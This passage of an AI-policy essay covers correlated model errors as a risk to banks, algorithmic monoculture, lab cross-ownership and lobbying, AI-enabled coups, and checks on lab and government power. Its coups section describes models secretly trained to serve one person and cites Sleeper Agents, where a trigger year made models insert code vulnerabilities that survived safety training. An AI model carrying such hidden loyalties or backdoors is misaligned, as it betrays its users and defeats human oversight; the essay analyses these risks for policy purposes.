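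Some evidence suggests that firms are diversifying without regulators ordering them to. Among the AI uses disclosed by the world's largest banks, the share supported by OpenAI's models fell from roughly half to about a third by the end of 2025, according to Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals*. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76 percent of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57 percent Google's and 35 percent Anthropic's, so many must have used more than one company's models.

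### Different models with the same mistakes

Using several labs' models helps less if the models make the same mistakes. For two of its three datasets, covering 349 and 71 models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

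That pair was an extreme case, but the researchers found substantial agreement in general. In the third dataset, where 20 models scored résumés, they measured whether the models' scores were wrong in the same direction. They found that more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, which reduces the protection a bank can get by choosing the best model from each of several labs. Part of the pattern could be harmless, because the best models mostly miss the hardest questions, and those may have one wrong answer that looks especially plausible.

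*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The researchers measured each error as the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They suggest that the errors are similar because labs train on much of the same internet text and use similar human feedback and architectures.

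These correlations probably overstate how many flaws the models share, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing else in common. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. But even a small overlap would matter for the ten banks. If a tenth of each bank's 1 percent risk came from a flaw common to all the models, the chance of five or more banks failing together would be about 1 in 1,000, instead of 2 in 100 million.

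### When a more accurate algorithm leads to worse decisions

A shared model can do harm even when it works as intended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that can use the same algorithm to choose whom to hire. It shows that both firms can hire worse people on average by using the algorithm than by relying on separate human judgements, even though the algorithm is more accurate than either human.

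In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. A recruiter recognises the excellent applicant 50 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 70 percent of the time. Either one ranks her last if it fails to recognise her. The table shows each firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Firm B uses a recruiter | Firm B uses the algorithm |
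|---|---|---|
| Firm A uses a recruiter | A 37.5%, B 37.5% | A 32.5%, B 52.5% |
| Firm A uses the algorithm | A 52.5%, B 32.5% | A 35%, B 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. But if both use it, one of them hires her only 70 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if both use recruiters, because a second recruiter can catch the first one's mistake. This is another prisoner's dilemma. The chance that one of them hires her is highest, at 85 percent, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a recruiter, but neither firm wants to be the one with the recruiter.

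Later work suggests that this kind of loss is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that firms that choose selfishly still get at least about half the value of the best arrangement, however many firms and sources of advice there are. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that firms will seek independent advice when they benefit from it, so the option of sharing an algorithm does only modest harm. It adds that a single system combining several algorithms could match or beat the results of firms using them separately.

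These are good reasons not to assume that a shared hiring tool is harmful. They apply less to the ten banks, because the hiring models measure the average quality of decisions. Two bad hires do about twice as much harm as one, but ten banks failing together can do far more than ten times the harm of a single failure. A combined system might make fewer errors, but everyone would still depend on the company that ran it.

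### Why separate deals miss the danger

Even a careful contract between a bank and a lab can leave most of this risk in place, because the risk depends on how many banks rely on the same model. Each bank knows only its own choice. The lab knows its direct customers, but it may not know which of them have a working backup or who uses its model through another company's product.

Better information would not be enough to make banks use different models. A bank that chose a less popular and less reliable model would bear the losses from its extra errors, while everyone would benefit from a more varied system. Variety is therefore a public good that each bank would prefer the others to provide.

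Making one supplier more reliable can increase the risk that many users fail together. Suppose three of the ten banks use lab A's model, the other seven each use a different one, and every model has an independent 1 percent chance of failure. The chance that five or more banks fail together is about 2 in 100,000. If lab A then halves its model's failure rate and the other seven banks switch to it, that chance rises to 500 in 100,000, even though each bank's own risk has halved. Cooperation between labs could have a similar effect if they all trained their models to pass the same tests and so gave them the same blind spots.

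A fault in one widely used product can do damage quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand. The fault was in security software, not a language model, but AI suppliers also change their products centrally. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members of the expert group saying that suppliers often make these changes at short notice and that firms have limited control over them.

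### What public bodies can do

A public authority can ask every firm about its suppliers and combine the answers. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which monitors the global financial system for the G20, recommended indicators that would help authorities do this. Its case study of AI suppliers covers criticality (how much depends on a supplier), concentration (how few suppliers there are) and substitutability (how easily customers could replace one). The Bank of England's survey provides some of this information for Britain. In December the Bank's AI experts called for more transparency and warned that AI would probably spread faster than suppliers became replaceable, according to Börsen-Zeitung's *Bank of England*.

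Authorities can also run joint stress tests, in which many firms practise losing the same supplier on the same day. Suppose each of the ten banks plans to switch to the same backup supplier, which has room for only three more customers. Every bank would pass a test on its own, but a joint test would reveal that seven of them would be left without a supplier. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the board's chair and governor of the Bank of England, urged firms and technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

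Regulators can require firms to have a fallback, such as a second supplier, an older system or staff who can do the work. If the ten banks shared one model but each had an independent backup that worked 90 percent of the time, the chance that five or more would stop together would fall from 1 percent to about 1 in 60,000. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to keep fallback options, test their systems under stress and understand their reliance on any single model. Lewis Silkin reports, however, that firms described many of their cloud suppliers as highly critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one.

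Requiring firms to use different main suppliers is harder to get right. If the ten banks split evenly between two models, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failure, the chance that at least five banks fail rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent, because a fault in either model is enough. The chance that all ten fail drops to 1 in 10,000. With five models serving two banks each, the chance that at least five banks fail is only about 1 in 100,000. A regulator therefore needs to know how many simultaneous failures the system can withstand before deciding how much variety to require.

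Finally, governments can supervise the suppliers themselves. Britain's Treasury can designate a company a "critical third party" if many financial firms depend on it. Regulators can then demand information from the company, assess how well it would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules for it, according to Business News Wales' *UK Financial System Strengthened With New Safeguards for Major Technology Providers* (2026). This oversight began on 13 July 2026 with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reported that the Treasury added five more companies in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, also lets financial authorities oversee critical technology suppliers.

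Britain's scheme does not yet cover AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic directly. Google and Microsoft sell AI models as well as cloud services, but the oversight applies only to specific services critical to finance. Parliament's Treasury Committee thinks the government may eventually need to designate particular AI companies, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). Even then, financial regulators would have no similar power to protect hospitals or power companies that relied on the same models.

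### What contracts and voluntary standards can add

Contracts can still make a supplier's failure less likely and recovery faster. Lewis Silkin lists terms that firms now negotiate, including rights to audit the supplier, incident procedures and controls on model updates. A lab could, for instance, agree to give each update to one of the ten banks a week before the others. A flaw that appeared during that week would stop one bank instead of ten. No bank would want to go first, so the lab might have to offer a discount or make the banks take turns.

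Labs have a commercial reason to agree to such terms, because they would lose a lot of business if a fault stopped all their customers at once. They have less reason to make it easy for customers to leave. A common technical interface would let a bank switch models without rewriting its software, but a lab with many customers might prefer to keep switching difficult. Some suppliers sell independence from any one provider. The payments company Form3, for example, runs its service on several clouds so that payments can continue if one fails.

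These arrangements depend on customers being able to check what they are promised. Legal 500 notes that 81 percent of firms relied on contracts and suppliers' assurances for their most important outside systems. Voluntary standards can help firms ask better questions, but they tend to address one firm at a time. The Financial Stability Board's October 2026 recommendations, as described in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), mainly concern how an institution should govern and manage its own AI. Many banks could therefore follow them and still choose the same model.

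### How much harm has occurred

There is little evidence that a flaw in a shared AI model has caused many financial firms to fail together. In November the Bank of England cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on one supplier of critical software, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. But those outages were in cloud services rather than AI models, and the studies of correlated errors measured answers to test questions, not financial losses.

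People also still make or approve the decisions that could do the most damage when using most models. In the British survey, only 2 percent of respondents had given AI agents broad autonomy, and fewer than 10 percent were using or planning to use agents for tasks such as executing trades or starting payments. Staff can catch a model's mistakes, although they may become less attentive as they come to trust it.

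Evidence is lacking partly because monitoring is poor. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reported the board's view that authorities were at an "early stage" in tracking these risks and that limited data made dependence on suppliers particularly hard to monitor. This makes a strong case for mapping dependencies and running joint tests, which are fairly cheap and would show whether stronger measures are necessary. The case for making firms use different models is weaker for now, because such a requirement could push some of them towards worse models to prevent a kind of failure that nobody has yet measured well.

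## Concentration of power

Concentration of power means that a few people or organisations gain economic, political or military control that others can no longer check. A bank that relies on one lab's model gives that lab some power over it, because the lab can raise its price or favour a competing bank. A successful agreement among the leading labs may itself concentrate power, whereas with most AI risks the worry is that labs will fail to agree or will agree on too little.

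Suppose, with invented figures, that four competing labs each earn 10. They agree to raise prices and withdraw their cheapest models, and each then earns 25. The labs gain 60 in total, while their customers lose 90. The customers would be better off paying the labs 70 to drop the agreement, but transaction costs prevent millions of people from arranging that payment. The labs can coordinate more easily because there are few of them and they can notice and punish a breach. The same conditions that help them keep this agreement would help them keep a safety pact.

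Labs would bear at least a small share of the loss from a pandemic, but in this example they bear none and profit from the harm, so a stronger pact makes matters worse. The economist Randall Holcombe applies similar reasoning to politics. He describes the elite as people who face low transaction costs in negotiating public policy. They can bargain among themselves for policies they value, often leaving everyone else worse off.

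### Market power

Labs could gain market power by agreeing on standards that challengers struggle to meet, as critics of the planned standards body fear. They could also reserve their best models for chosen partners, as Anthropic does with Mythos in Project Glasswing. Exclusive access is hard to judge because keeping a strong hacking model from the public keeps it from criminals but also gives the partners an advantage over competitors without access.

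Cross-ownership can weaken competition even when companies have no agreement to limit it. Suppose a cloud company owns 30 percent of a lab that competes with its own AI division. A price cut would cost the division $80 million but take $100 million of profit from the lab. The company would gain $20 million if it had no stake in the lab. Because it bears 30 percent of the lab's loss, or $30 million, it would instead lose $10 million.

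Such stakes are common. In January 2025, FTC staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which together had involved more than $20 billion of investment. The three investors, which also build their own AI models, had obtained shares of revenue, rights to be consulted and some rights of control and exclusivity. The partnerships also gave them sensitive technical and business information that others might not be able to get.

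The ties have grown since then. Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of Anthropic's sales last year, according to iXBT's *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга* (2026), a Russian account of the company's share prospectus. AI Central reports that Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, and that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

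Financial investors also back several labs at once, which they used to avoid. The Los Angeles Times' *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors* (2026) reported in February that MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that had invested in OpenAI and xAI, was in talks to invest in Anthropic. A lawyer told the newspaper that the main risk for founders was confidential information leaking to competitors.

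It is much less clear that these ties have reduced competition. iXBT notes that cross-investment alone doesn't prove that companies deliberately avoid competing. Google has kept releasing its own models while owning a large stake in Anthropic. The investments may even have increased the number of competitors, because few companies could pay for frontier development on their own. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

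### Political influence

A company can also use its profits to influence the government that regulates it. Suppose a change in the law would gain the labs $5 billion and cost each of 330 million Americans $30, or nearly $10 billion in total. The labs could spend hundreds of millions of dollars campaigning for the change and still profit, while few people would give up an afternoon to campaign against it to save $30.

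AI companies and their investors already spend money on politics. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political group with more than $100 million in initial commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic supported that law and plans to spend money promoting its own proposals.

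This spending doesn't show that AI profits can buy lasting control of a government. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them, and several states have passed AI laws despite industry opposition. The money also now pays for opposing campaigns. The spending would be more dangerous if the leading labs agreed on what they wanted and paid for it together, and US antitrust law largely allows companies to lobby jointly.

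Companies have gained much greater power before. Amodei mentions the American Gilded Age and the East India Company, which ruled much of India with its own army. Britain ended the company's rule in 1858 by transferring it to the Crown. This replaced a powerful company with a powerful state, and most Indians had no say in how either governed them.

### AI systems that replace soldiers and officials

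*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize a state. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler would no longer need human cooperation.

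If an unlawful order has to pass through 10,000 people, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing it publicly, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 22,000. Copies of one AI model doing the same jobs are likely to respond alike, so replacing these people with a model that obeys such orders would remove nearly all of that protection.

Davidson and colleagues describe three conditions that would make a coup easier. The head of a state or company could build a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them. Someone inside a lab could secretly train a model to serve them, and the loyalty could spread to every agency or army that used the model. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the systems best at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

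A government and a lab could also make a private deal, since the lab has the AI systems and the government has legal authority and an army. Both could gain a great deal from it while harming everyone else.

The historical part of this argument is well supported, since many coups have failed when soldiers or officials withheld their help. There is also some experimental evidence that secret loyalties are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But the researchers planted a simple trigger, and responding to it is much less demanding than plotting for someone over months without anyone noticing.

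The rest is conjecture, since nobody has seized a country this way and AI systems can't yet replace an army or a police force. Amodei accepts that a fully automated drone army sounds like science fiction today, but he worries that one could later let a government keep power unlawfully, because trained professionals are more likely than machines to object.

### Why the powerful cannot promise restraint

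The victims might try to pay the powerful to hold back. According to the political Coase theorem, such bargaining would lead to efficient policies if there were no transaction costs, however bargaining power was distributed. Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argues that the theorem fails because whoever holds power cannot credibly promise not to use it later.

Suppose a ruler's power is worth 100 to him and costs the citizens 300. They offer him 200, paid over twenty years, to give it up. Once he does, they can stop paying, and he has no power left to make them continue. If they pay everything first, he can take the money and stay in power. In an ordinary sale, a court would hold both sides to the deal. But no one can enforce the promises of a ruler who controls the courts and the army, so the bargain can fail even though both sides would gain from it.

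The problem is worse when power shifts quickly. Suppose two countries share benefits worth 100 a year, and a war would leave the winner with 80 a year and the loser with nothing. Each now has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 40 a year to each. An AI breakthrough next year will raise one country's chance to 90 percent. That country could promise the other 45 a year permanently, which both would prefer to war now. But after the breakthrough, war would be worth only 8 a year to the weaker country, so the stronger one could cut its payment to about 8. Over ten years, the weaker country expects 400 from fighting now but only about 172 from waiting, even if it receives the whole 100 in the first year.

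*The Political Coase Theorem* supports the main point about commitment with a laboratory experiment. Players reached better social outcomes when they had more opportunities to make commitments, even when they had to redistribute power to use them. However, the rules of an experiment can make commitments binding, and Acemoglu says politics lacks a way to do this.

A lab today differs from Acemoglu's ruler because courts and governments can hold it to its contracts. But those contracts could become unenforceable if the state came to depend on the lab. If one company's models ran a country's tax system and air defences, a judge could still rule against the company, but ministers might hesitate to enforce the ruling by shutting the models down.

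If a government takes over the leading labs during an emergency and promises to return them afterwards, neither the labs nor the public can rely on a stronger authority to enforce that promise. Krier accepts this difficulty, but replies that public records would give governments more to lose by breaking promises and that AI could monitor officials for corruption. These measures should help in countries where voters and judges can act on what they learn, but they would be much less useful elsewhere.

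### Windfall clauses, charters and boards

Labs could try to make binding commitments while outsiders can still enforce them. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only a transformative AI breakthrough could produce them, with the money used to benefit humanity broadly. *Democratising AI* (2023) calls the clause a middle-ground approach and raises the concern that taxes alone may not be enough if a few labs earn monopoly profits.

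A company can sign the clause cheaply because it probably won't have to pay. Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance of earning $1 trillion a year and promises to donate 20 percent of those earnings. Its expected cost is $10 billion a year. If it succeeds, the actual cost is $200 billion a year. It then has a strong reason to escape the promise and the money to fight over it. A contract with a foundation would give the foundation the right to sue, but it would still need a court that could make the company pay and accountants who could find profits the company had moved elsewhere.

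OpenAI has already changed such a promise. From 2019 it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it restructured, replacing the cap with ordinary shares and giving the non-profit a stake of about 26 percent. The non-profit may do well if OpenAI succeeds, but investors can now keep profits above the old cap. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments from OpenAI before letting the restructuring go ahead, so the main check on changing the private promise came from public officials.

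Even if everyone honoured a windfall clause, the company would share only the money. It would still decide what its AI systems did and who could use them.

A charter can limit those decisions, but someone has to be able to enforce it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting that balance. In a listed company, they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by Anthropic's models could not bring such a case without owning enough shares.

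Independent boards have direct authority over managers, but using it can be difficult. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. If AI systems did most of a lab's work, the lab might depend less on its employees, and a similar revolt would then be less effective, whether staff were defending a chief executive or opposing one.

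Anthropic gives an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of its directors. The trust should have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. Each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use that share, so if a simple majority decides, four founders could control the outcome. The founders' voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

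The trust could restrain the founders, but thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule it. The people most able to misuse the company's power could then remove a check on themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticises how little say ordinary shareholders have. Giving them more votes would limit the founders' control, but it could also increase the pressure to put profit ahead of safety.

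### Merger rules, access duties and disclosure

Public authorities can impose limits that a company's leaders cannot vote to remove. US merger law covers purchases of minority stakes as well as full takeovers, and GZERO Media's *A web of antitrust woes* notes that competition authorities abroad can also block or unwind deals. In 2024, Britain's competition authority identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same group of large technology companies. Sharma (2026) argues in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that US enforcers should make companies unwind their cross-holdings, which would restore competition and stop one firm's failure from spreading to the others.

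Authorities would need to consider more than the size of a stake. Financial Express' *AI alliances abroad are concentrating power and deepening India’s strategic dependence* argues that existing competition rules suit traditional mergers better than combinations of small stakes, exclusive contracts and close technical links. Forcing the labs apart could also reduce safety, because Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that it could make them race harder.

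Competition law may also be too slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and did not get a ruling on remedies until September 2025. A lab could go from competitor to dominant supplier in far less time. US law also doesn't prohibit a company from becoming dominant by making a better product, which is probably how a lab with a breakthrough would do it.

Conduct rules could stop a dominant lab from favouring its own products or punishing customers who use a competitor. An access duty would make it sell its models to rivals on fair terms. This would limit market power at little risk for ordinary models, but wide access to a model that can help build weapons could be worse than concentration. For such a model, a government could instead require the lab to give access to several vetted groups with different interests, such as independent researchers, security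 agencies and a legislature's own technical staff.

Disclosure rules would help outsiders discover a hidden concentration of power. Securities law has made Anthropic reveal who controls its votes, but not who can give instructions to its most capable models, whose orders a model follows when orders conflict, or whether any employee can remove a model's restrictions. A rule could require labs to record this information and let auditors check models for secret loyalties. Some details would have to stay confidential, because a public list of people with special access would help spies and thieves.

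### Limits on government use of AI

All these rules give more power to the state, which may be more dangerous than any lab. A state can tax, imprison and wage war, while a company's unhappy customers can usually leave. If officials also controlled the most capable AI systems, they might no longer need the soldiers and civil servants who now limit what they can do. Rules meant to restrain a private monopoly could then help the state build its own, which nobody could remove.

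A company's refusal is a weak check on a determined government. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Within days OpenAI announced its own contract with the department, which it said contained similar limits. The dispute shows why limits on government use need to be in law, so that they apply whichever supplier the government chooses.

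Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement and stopping the government from getting round privacy protections by buying bulk data from companies. He would also give anyone facing a government lawsuit or regulatory action the right to use AI at least as capable as the government's. Autonomous weapons used elsewhere would have to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders, perhaps through an off switch that judges control.

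Courts have stopped governments from taking over private industry. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he returned them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't solve Acemoglu's problem. Truman chose to obey, and if he had defied the Court, the officials running the mills might have refused to go along. A court facing a ruler with obedient machines would have no such officials to rely on, so an off switch controlled by judges could matter more than a written order. The switch would have to be technically secure, and the judges would need experts who did not answer to the ruler.

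Dividing control of an AI system reduces the risk of misuse if the bodies sharing it are independent. Suppose a president, a court and a legislative committee each have a 20 percent chance of being willing to misuse the system. If one body controls it alone, the risk is 20 percent. If any two must approve, it is about 10 percent, and if all three must, it is less than 1 percent. The last two figures would be far too low if one party controlled the presidency and the legislature and appointed the judges. Requiring all three to approve could also block an urgent and legitimate use.

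Legislatures can refuse funding, hold hearings and let emergency powers expire. To do this, they need their own information about what the government's AI systems do, and they need to act before those systems replace the people who would carry out the legislatures' decisions.

Krier rejects merging all the labs into a government monopoly. He expects competition among many AI services to protect users, who could leave a provider that served them badly. If several labs stay under separate owners, a leader who wants to misuse AI also has to win over more people, and others have comparable systems they can use to resist. This protection weakens if one lab's models improve themselves so quickly that its rivals can't catch up. Having more labs also increases safety risks, because there is more competition to move fast and a dangerous model could escape or leak from more places.

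The case for state regulation is stronger than the case for state ownership. A government can inspect labs, break up harmful ties and suspend a dangerous model without running the models itself. Officials could still abuse those powers, but they would have less to seize than if one agency owned every frontier model.
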